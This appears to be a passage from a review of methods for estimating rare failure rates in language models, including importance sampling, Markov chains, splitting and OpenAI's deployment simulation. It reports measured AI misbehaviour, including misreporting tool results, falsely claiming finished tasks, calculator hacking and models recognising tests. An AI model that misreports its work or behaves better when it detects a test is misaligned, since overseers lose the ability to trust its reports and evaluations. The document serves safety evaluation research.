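| Temperature 1 | 2% |
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% |
| Temperature 1, top-p at 0.95 | 0 |

For a prompt with the opposite probabilities, 0.98 for compliance and 0.02 for refusal, the model would fail every time with greedy decoding or top-p, and less often at a higher temperature. The effect of temperature on a benchmark's average therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

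Studies of temperature give mixed results. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models 2,650 prompts and looked at the ones each model refused under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused coherently in 91.9% of sampled answers on average. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent non-refusal in ten samples. Some of those non-refusals may be harmless, because the prompts included requests that a model should answer.

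In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) sampled 100 answers to each prompt at each temperature. The average failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 6.8% at 0.7 and 7.6% at 1. Repeated answers hardly vary at temperature 0, so the model may have failed every time on about one prompt in 18. Broadwater instead takes the failures at that setting as a sign that unsafe behaviour is random even there.

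*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) found that a higher temperature made answers less consistent but not more harmful. Larsen gave four models 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For Llama-3.1-8B, the label varied across the five answers for 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet across the four models, full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that some of those answers were too incoherent to help. Another possible reason is that, at higher temperatures, models more often refuse prompts they usually answer.

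The variation at temperature 0 in Larsen's test has two likely sources. Graphics processors can round the same calculation differently from run to run, which occasionally changes the most likely token, and the judge sometimes labels similar answers differently. Larsen recommends one answer per prompt with greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. Those numbers are meant to identify a model's usual response and are far too small for finding rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 100 answers, a sample of three has only a 3% chance of including it.

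Truncation can make a failure impossible, because an answer has zero probability if it needs a token outside the set that truncation keeps (the "truncation set" in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, 2026). How much this matters in practice is uncertain. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering and found that top-p and top-k settings made no significant difference. Raising the temperature to 1.2 mattered more, lowering a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 from 30% to below 20%. By contrast, *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) found that small changes to decoding settings could greatly alter how vulnerable a model was.

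Because the effects vary this much, an evaluator should use the deployed system's decoding rule. Broadwater notes that benchmarks often take a single answer at temperature 0, and such a result doesn't carry over to a product that samples. If users can set the temperature, the test has to cover the range they can choose.

A developer can also choose a rule that makes the greedy answer informative about what the system will return. Howard and colleagues' system starts to write a greedy answer and returns it if it is a refusal. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples at the high temperature as usual. This raised the share of greedy refusals that remained refusals at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%.

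### What plain sampling can establish

The simplest way to estimate an elicitation probability is to sample n answers and divide the number of failures by n. If the true probability is p and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails on a prompt once in 1,000 answers on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.1% with one answer, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000.

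The same formula gives an upper bound when no failure appears. The chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. If the true probability were above this bound, a run of n safe answers would occur less than 5% of the time. The approximation works well once n reaches a few dozen, but the exact formula is better for short runs.

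| Safe answers in a row | Upper bound on the elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

One safe sampled answer therefore rules out very little. Even that bound doesn't apply to a greedy answer, because it is not a random draw. The bound also assumes that the judge catches every failure, and it doubles if the judge catches only half of them.

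Estimating the failure probability p takes many more samples than putting a bound on it. With n sampled answers, the typical random error, as a share of p, is about 1/√(np). Reducing that error to 10% requires about 100 observed failures, which takes a million answers if p is one in 10,000 and 100 billion if p is one in a billion.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoid this work by choosing one harmful answer in advance and calculating the probability that the model would write exactly that text. This takes a single pass through the network. But a model can give the same harmful information in many other wordings, so this figure may be far from the probability that it gives any harmful answer.

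### How importance sampling works

In *importance sampling*, the evaluator samples from a *proposal model*, a version of the target model altered to fail more often. The evaluator then weights each failing answer to correct for how much the alteration changed its probability.

Let P(x) be the probability that the target model gives answer x to the prompt, Q(x) the probability that the proposal model does, and h(x) a marker that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(x) × h(x) over all possible answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(x) changes nothing:

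p = sum of P(x) × h(x) = sum of Q(x) × [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is the average of [P(x) ÷ Q(x)] × h(x) when the answers come from the proposal model. An evaluator can therefore estimate the failure probability by sampling n answers from the proposal model, adding up the weights P(x) ÷ Q(x) of the failures, and dividing by n. Over many repetitions, these estimates average to the true probability, provided the proposal model can produce every failing answer the target model can.

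Suppose a target model can give only three answers to a prompt. A is safe, while B and C are failures. The table gives each answer's probability under the target model and two proposal models.

| Answer | Target | Good proposal | Weight | Poor proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, safe | 0.999 | 0.5 | Not used | 0.5 | Not used |
| B, failure | 0.0008 | 0.4 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.8 |
| C, failure | 0.0002 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.499 | 0.0004 |

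The true elicitation probability is 0.0008 + 0.0002, or 0.001. If the evaluator samples 100 answers from the good proposal, about 50 will be failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimate is then 50 × 0.002 ÷ 100, or 0.001. The number of failures will vary by about five from one set of 100 to the next, so the typical error is 10%. Plain sampling from the target model would need about 100,000 answers to match that error, and a set of 100 answers sampled this way would contain no failures 90% of the time.

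This makes it important that the judge does not flag safe answers. With the good proposal, answer A would have a weight of about 2, so falsely flagging it once would add 0.02 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true value.

The weights also have to use the deployed decoding rule. If that rule truncates the sampling distribution, P(x) is the probability after truncation, and a failing answer that the rule excludes gets a weight of zero.

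### Why a poor proposal model gives unstable weights

The poor proposal in the table fails as often as the good one, but nearly all its failures are answer C, which accounts for only a fifth of the target's failures. B is missing from about 90% of samples of 100 answers, and the estimate is then about 0.0002, a fifth of the true value. If B appears once, its weight of 0.8 raises the estimate to about 0.008, eight times the true value. The average over many repetitions is still 0.001, but hardly any single estimate is close to it.

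A common check is the *effective sample size*, which treats uneven weights as equivalent to a smaller number of equal ones:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If a sample from the poor proposal contains one B and 49 Cs, the effective sample size of those 50 failures is about 1, so the evaluator can tell that one answer dominates the estimate. But if the sample contains only Cs, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 50, even though the estimate is five times too low. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that the effective sample size can look excellent when a sample has missed a whole way of failing.

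Long answers make the problem worse, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' probability ratios. If the proposal model makes every token of a 200-token answer 5% less likely than the target does, the answer's weight is about 28,500.

The ideal proposal model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal p, so one sample would give p exactly. Nobody can build that model without already knowing p, so in practice the aim is to make failures common while changing their relative frequencies as little as possible.

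### Ten to 20 times fewer samples on harmful requests

Angell and colleagues built several proposal models for each target by altering the target to different degrees. Stronger alterations produce more failures but also move the proposal further from the target, which makes the weights less even. The team used 10% of the requests to choose the proposal model expected to give the most stable estimates, then used it for all the requests.

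They also limited the weights by keeping the proposal close to the target in two ways. First, they mixed some of the target's probabilities into the proposal's at each token. If half of the mixture comes from the target, no token's ratio can exceed 2. Second, they switched back to the unaltered target after the first few tokens, so that the two models' probabilities were identical from then on and canceled out of the weight. With a half-and-half mixture and a switch after ten tokens, the weight of an answer could not exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024, however long the answer was.

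With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. The team could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 with 500 samples. The same number of plain samples would contain no such failure 95% of the time. Overall, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but that figure leaves out the work of building and choosing the proposal model and calculating the probability of each answer under both models.

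The method also worked for failures that don't involve a harmful request. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for flattery and 20 to test for invented facts. One question was about the mating habits of a fictional tree octopus. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes replied that it could find no information and sometimes made up details. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

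These checks are informative only for failure rates of about one in 10,000 or higher, because the plain estimates used for comparison came from 10,000 answers. The comparison excluded requests with no failures among those answers. Even a plain estimate of one in 1,000 rests on only ten failures, so the true rate could reasonably be between about 0.5 and 1.8 in 1,000.

### The same request in other words

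Because their estimate took less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the wording of a request matters. They asked Grok-3, a language model from xAI, to rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. In one case, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million for the original request to 19% for the rewrite most likely to produce a harmful answer.

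The high estimates are better supported than the low ones. When the team sampled plainly from the rewrites with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared after fewer attempts. But 10,000 plain samples are too few to confirm a probability of one in a million, let alone five in a trillion, the lowest non-zero estimate in their examples. Some of the low estimates may be too low because the proposal model missed the target's usual way of failing, as in the example with answers B and C. We can be confident that some harmless-looking wording changes make a rare failure common, but not that the increase is exactly 200,000-fold.

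An elicitation probability is therefore a poor guide to how a model will respond to a topic. The risk may be very different for a user who words the same request slightly differently.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains an altered copy of the target model for each event. The training rewards the copy for making the event more likely and penalises it for moving away from the target's probabilities. The method strengthens the penalty when the effective sample size falls too low and relaxes it when the weights are even. The event stayed rare when the penalty was too strong, but under too weak a penalty the copy produced the event in only a few ways and the estimates were much too low.

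The team wanted events whose true probabilities they could check. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a chosen word in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. They could estimate the probability of such an event even from samples in which the word never appeared. At each step of an ordinary sample, the network gives the probability that the word comes next. Adding these probabilities until the word appears or the continuation ends gives an estimate that is correct on average. This gave reference values accurate to about 1%, even for events with probabilities near one in a billion. The other events required several words to appear together, or a simple classifier to rate the text as profane.

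They counted how many samples a method needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. On GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, they looked at words with a probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million over 50 tokens. Iterative Unalignment needed about 1,100 samples after training, and plain sampling needed about 92 million. Even with training included, it was still more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in this probability range, at every level of accuracy shown.

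Training is worthwhile only for rare events. The next table covers events in which GPT-2 Small writes three chosen words in a given order within ten tokens. The last column gives the total compute used by plain sampling divided by that used by Iterative Unalignment, so a figure below 1 means plain sampling used less.

| Probability of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Efficiency gain, including training |
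|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.4 |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 5.8 in a million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in a million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates on events with a probability of around one in 10,000. At that rate, training a new copy of the model for every event would have taken more compute than it saved. Their approach instead uses one proposal model for many requests, which spreads out the training compute.

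The gains also shrank when the events became more complicated. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest gain, counting training, was 11-fold, because the altered copy had to cover every order in which the target might produce them. The gain was also smaller on a larger model. For a single word appearing within ten tokens, the method reduced the number of samples needed about 250,000-fold on GPT-2 Small and about 93,000-fold on Gemma-2, which has 2.6 billion parameters.

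Both models are much smaller than current frontier models, and a chosen word is much easier to work with than a harmful act. Training can directly raise the probability of a word, but there may be no such obvious signal for deception or for an agent deleting important data. Yang and colleagues suggest using a step the act requires, such as issuing a delete command, as the signal. In early experiments, their method could handle a signal that also covered other events, but the errors grew as the signal matched the target behavior less closely.

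### Sampling with a Markov chain

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, estimate rare probabilities without building a proposal model. They use a *Markov chain*, a sequence in which each item depends only on the one before it. Here, each item is a complete answer, and each step rewrites part of the previous one. The tester needs a score that rises as an answer gets closer to the behaviour of interest. The procedure repeats these steps:

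1. Cut the current answer at a random point.
2. Have the target model write a new ending from there.
3. If the new answer has a higher score, keep it.
4. If it has a lower score, keep it with a probability of e^(−b × drop in score), and otherwise return to the old answer.

The number b sets how strongly the chain favours high scores. With b = 1, a new ending that lowers the score by 2 is kept about 14% of the time. For answers of equal length, the chain eventually visits each answer in proportion to its probability under the target model multiplied by e^(b × score). The tester knows e^(b × score) and can divide it out, as with the weights in importance sampling. Dorman and colleagues gradually increase b and combine the samples from all the settings with some ordinary samples.

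Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with about 8 million parameters that writes stories for young children. One of their scores was a readability index, which estimates the reading age a text requires, so very difficult text counts as a failure for this model. Using about as many generated tokens as 4.2 million plain samples, the chain measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. For the rarest texts, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates by nearly their own size, and they consider the estimates for these texts likely to be right only to the nearest order of magnitude.

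Among the rare texts the chain found, many of the least readable repeated a syllable dozens of times, yet the model gave this repetitive text a fairly high probability. Dorman and colleagues suggest that a developer could use repetition as an easily checked warning sign and stop such text before it is complete.

The method needs only completions, not the model's weights or token probabilities, so someone outside the company that owns a model could use it if the service lets them restart an answer from the middle. Angell and colleagues' method requires the weights.

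The chain may struggle to find events that no gradual path leads to. Yang and colleagues ran it on their single-word events with 38% more computing than one of their own estimates took, including training. It was accurate for moderately rare words but found no instance of any word with a probability below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the chain's small steps, which make it hard to reach an unusual answer that has little in common with the current one. Yang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, but Dorman and colleagues also warn that a behaviour that is nearly always absent needs a smoother substitute score to guide the chain.

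### Why fuzzers do without weights

Fuzzers also move away from a learned distribution to make failures more common, but they don't record how far they move. Suppose a network trained on PDF objects gives the expected next character a probability of 0.98 and the least likely one 0.0001. SampleFuzz, the method that Godefroid and colleagues used on the Edge parser, would write the least likely character there about one time in ten, nearly 1,000 times as often as the network would. Because SampleFuzz doesn't record this difference, if 2% of its files crashed the parser, we couldn't infer how often files drawn from the unaltered network would.

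The probabilities would be hard to recover from a coverage-guided fuzzer, because its chance of producing a particular input depends on every earlier input it kept and altered. Gideoni and Gal (2026), in *Distribution Matching Evolutionary Algorithms for Rare Event Sampling*, show that some searches of this general kind, which alter candidates and keep the best, approximate Markov chain sampling. Their own algorithm adds importance weights, dividing each candidate's reward by the probability that the generator would produce it. But it is designed to find many different good solutions, so it aims to sample them in proportion to their reward, not their original probability, and would not show how often the generator produces them by itself.

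Fuzzers don't need importance weights because they alter the input and run it on the real program. Any crash is real, however unlikely the file that caused it, and the developer can fix it. Importance sampling alters the model being tested, so a harmful answer from the altered model (the proposal) is not by itself a failure of the original (the target). The target might give that answer once in 1,000 attempts or less than once in the lifetime of the product, and only the importance weight distinguishes these cases.

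## How often does a model fail across the prompts it will meet?

A model's measured failure rate depends on which prompts the evaluator counts. On a set of prompts chosen to be hard, GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of its replies. In ordinary ChatGPT use, Williams and colleagues found such content in 0.11% of replies, about 60 times less often. The hard prompts also missed some failures. GPT-5.4 helped with non-violent crime in 0.0% of its replies to them, but in about 11 of every 100,000 ordinary replies.

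### A rate needs a stated distribution of prompts

A failure rate across prompts is an average of elicitation probabilities, weighted by how common each prompt is:

failure rate = sum over all prompts of (share of the prompt × its elicitation probability)

Suppose 99.9% of prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the other 0.1%, which concern a sensitive subject, each have a probability of one in 100. The failure rate is then about 1.1 in 100,000, and the sensitive prompts cause nearly all the failures. If their share grows to 0.3%, the rate rises to about 3.1 in 100,000, although the model hasn't changed.

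Evaluators have chosen very different distributions of prompts. OpenAI built its hard prompts around real conversations that its existing models handled badly. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on these prompts do not represent average use. Those rates can still show whether a new model has improved on known weaknesses.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) instead uses maths problems generated from templates, so the distribution of problems is known exactly. A few versions of the problems cause most of the failures. The method learns to sample those versions more often, then uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate over all versions. Among models that all exceeded 99.9% accuracy, failure rates differed by up to a factor of 2.4. These rates apply to the templates and are weak evidence of how often the models fail on other questions people ask.

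### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues' method, Deployment Simulation, takes its prompts from what users recently wrote. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
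4. Have a judge label each reply for the known kinds. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare.

A random sample contains subjects in roughly their real proportions, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess how common each one is. The method assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. It also replaces only one reply per conversation, so it can miss problems that develop as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early experiments, however, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

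The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and API use, so the rates may not hold for those.

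The forecasts for GPT-5.4 covered 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned what a reply contained or encouraged, such as hate or unhealthy emotional dependence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or misreporting what a tool returned.

### Did the forecasts beat simpler ones?

Williams and colleagues first asked whether a category would become more or less common than with the previous model. When the real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the hard prompts.

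These percentages rest on only 13 cases, of which the simulation got 12 right and the hard prompts seven. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a 0.0% failure rate on the hard prompts, which therefore predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16. The 92% also applies only to categories that changed by 1.5-fold, which an evaluator can't identify before release.

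Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, as failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hiding uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
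| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the method's best case, misreporting of tool results tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Across all the models studied, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 7 or 15.

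Yet the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same (p = 0.66), though it was closer for 11 of the 20 categories. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so assuming no change was already nearly right for them, and the simulation added errors of its own. It was closer in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, and in three of the other nine. A developer can therefore use it to look for large changes, but the small changes it predicts may not be real.

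The simulation's advantage over the hard prompts is also less certain than it looks. To turn scores on those prompts into rates, the team fitted a curve for each category to the results of three earlier models. The simulation came closer to the real rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the team had improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the real rates, and they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing those rates. With the forecasts filed before release, the advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

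### The calculator error

In calculator hacking, a model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Chance can't explain the difference, because the real rate would have produced about 70 cases in 200,000 replayed conversations, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

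To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Because these prompts came from the right distribution, any remaining difference from real use had to come from how the simulation ran the model. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of only about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was software that ran the model differently from ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it.

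OpenAI reports a median simulation error of 1.2-fold for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. That figure comes from GPT-5.5 replaying its own conversations, so it leaves out any error from users changing what they ask. It is not yet evidence that the forecasts have improved. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with the real rates.

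### Failures too rare for a replay

A simulation can count only the failures that occur in its sample. OpenAI puts the limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a replay of 200,000 conversations would contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

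Discovering an unfamiliar kind of failure takes more examples than counting a familiar one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. A failure with a rate of 0.003% would appear about 20 times in that sample, with only about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit found no new kind of failure, which suggests that none occurred at a rate above 0.003%.

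The suggestion depends on the quality of the audit. The evidence that the audit works comes from calculator hacking, a behaviour that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team found the behaviour when they ran the audit on a simulation of that model's release, so they would have known about it in advance. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common kind of failure.

### Testing with public conversations

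Outside evaluators can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for sharing their chats. Replaying 100,000 of these conversations gave an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private conversations. Replaying WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

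Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked at where these forecasts fail. In their wider set of five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were roughly 37 times larger for six categories related to tools and longer tasks, such as promising to work in the background. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. Still, WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to real use, even though no model behaved that way in the original conversations.

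Public prompts also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll sampled replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 flag any reply it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool in which an auditor model invents difficult scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order.

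This agreement is puzzling, because everyday chats should reveal little about the severe failures that Petri tests for. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may be measuring a general tendency to behave well. They also suggest that common faults, such as invented facts, may determine much of Petri's overall score. If so, neither ranking shows which model is most likely to cause a rare disaster. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. Using another judge hardly changed the order, but that judge was an OpenAI model too.

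### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

A failure rate measured in tests is misleading if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that models' awareness of being tested had already affected the results of some alignment tests. Transformer reported that, according to the testing organisation Apollo Research, low rates of misbehaviour in a later model, GPT-6 Astra, were weak evidence about its alignment because it recognised tests more often.

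Williams and colleagues measured this in three ways with GPT-5.2. First, they showed complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. The copy labelled 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, including coding and maths benchmarks, the figure was at least 98.9%. The copy relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

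A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise, so the team also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of those from alignment tests. The third measure was any reasoning about how someone might check or grade the reply, which appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of alignment tests. On all three measures, the simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

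In that comparison GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations, but a new model has to continue conversations that an older model began. It might notice that the earlier replies are unlike its own and suspect a test. When GPT-5.4 replayed GPT-5.2's conversations, its reasoning mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use. Neither figure includes cases where the model thought it was being tested but didn't write that down.

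### Realism and the pass rate

Replays are much harder to keep realistic when the model uses tools. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used GPT-5.4 to generate the tools' responses, and tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff.

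To measure realism, the team showed another copy of GPT-5.4 one real and one simulated ending to the same task and asked which was real. At first, it picked the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The team then supplied the model that invented the responses with the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past responses from the same tools and read-only access to online services. The figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI later ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

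The 49.5% is the nearest equivalent here to a fuzzer's pass rate, but the two differ in what counts as a good result. Slightly wrong inputs help a fuzzer, as Godefroid and colleagues found with PDF files. Unrealistic conversations, whether or not the model fails on them, only add error to an estimate of how often users will meet a failure.

A parser applies the program's own rules, so its result shows directly how the program treats the file. The realism score, by contrast, depends on how observant the comparing model is. A careless model would score close to 50% even if the simulation were unrealistic. The team reduced this risk by alternately improving the comparison prompt and the simulation over eight rounds.

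### Estimating a rate below one in 200,000

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set out the problem of finding such small rates without an enormous sample. They call it *low probability estimation*. Given a distribution of inputs D, a model M and a precise test C for the behaviour, the task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), where x is an input drawn from D

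They give two main reasons to care about behaviour that never appears in training. A system in use may handle far more inputs than it did in training, and some failures would be unacceptable even once. Inputs that are rare in training may also become common later, especially if an attacker chooses them.

In their experiments the model decodes greedily, so all the randomness comes from the inputs. When estimating an elicitation probability, it comes from sampling the outputs instead. The behaviour they measure is the model ranking one chosen token as the most likely next token. The inputs come from eight artificial distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal digits or English words in random order. A program draws each token independently.

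Wu and Hilton used tiny models, with one, two or four layers, so that they could find the correct probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens.

Two of the four methods use importance sampling, changing the distribution of inputs rather than the model. One raises the probability of input tokens that tend to favour the chosen output, treating each position separately. The other uses a Markov chain that changes one token at a time, so it can find tokens that favour that output only in combination.

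The other two methods need no input that produces the behaviour. The better of them, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two parts. Suppose the model outputs the chosen token only when both parts are unusually high. In 1,000 samples, one has a high first part and another has a high second part, so the model never outputs the token. Pairing every first part with every second part gives a million combinations, one of which would produce the token, so QLD estimates a probability of one in a million. That estimate is right if the parts vary independently, but too low if they tend to be high together. The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the chosen token's score and the highest score, and extends the curve to the point where the gap closes.

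Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods like QLD, because searching for a failing input is sometimes hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns any input into a seemingly random string. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular string, but if every string is about equally likely, its probability is easy to work out. A fuzzer would be useless here because it can report only failures it has found.

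### One in a million as six steps of one in ten

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. *SCARCE* (2026) traces one version, called subset simulation, to engineers who estimate how likely a structure is to fail. The evaluator needs a score that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. With 1,000 prompts, the procedure is:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from the chosen distribution and score the model's reply to each.
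2. Set a threshold that only the top 100 prompts reach, and discard the rest.
3. Make small random changes to the survivors until there are 1,000 prompts again. Reject any change that takes a prompt below the threshold, and accept the others at a rate that keeps common prompts common.
4. Return to step 2 with the new prompts, and stop when a tenth of them produce the failure itself.

Each threshold keeps one prompt in ten. If the failure is the sixth threshold, its probability is

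0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000001

or one in a million. The first set needs 1,000 runs of the model and each of the next five needs 900 more, for a total of 5,500. If the altered prompts were as good as independent ones, the typical error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need around 18 million runs to match it. In practice, altered copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

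Splitting resembles coverage-guided fuzzing. It could find the letters "BZh" in the same three stages as the fuzzer in the earlier example. It would also record that one random byte in 256 passes each stage, and multiply these shares to get the chance that three random bytes spell "BZh", about one in 17 million. A fuzzer keeps the successful input but not the shares. Like the fuzzer, splitting makes no progress if partly correct inputs score no higher than wrong ones.

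*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related method to the answers to one fixed prompt.

### Is it worse to guess too low or too high?

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test. Changing words one at a time often fails to bring a model gradually closer to a chosen output, so they instead changed the model's final activations, which can be adjusted in tiny steps. They scored the activations by how far the chosen token was from being the most likely one.

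They also questioned how to compare estimators. If the true probability is t and the estimate is e, Wu and Hilton's penalty is

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

The penalty is about 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, about 6.7 for one ten times too low, and infinite for an estimate of zero. Importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it finds no input that produces them. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice. Parulekar and Liu designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

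The best method then depended on that decision. When errors in both directions were about equally bad, splitting did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly matched it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were much worse, QLD did best because its estimates are usually too high. A developer may therefore prefer QLD when deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare enough to accept, but would lose time to its false alarms when deciding which of many failures to investigate first. Importance sampling did worse than in Wu and Hilton's comparison, probably because its estimates of zero were now scored without adjustment.

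Both methods that work on activations can also count failures that can't happen, because an activation that produces the failure may not correspond to any text. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. At a probability of one in a billion, 4.3 billion inputs produce only about four cases, so the reference value could easily be off by half. Nobody has yet shown that the ranking holds for models with more than four layers.

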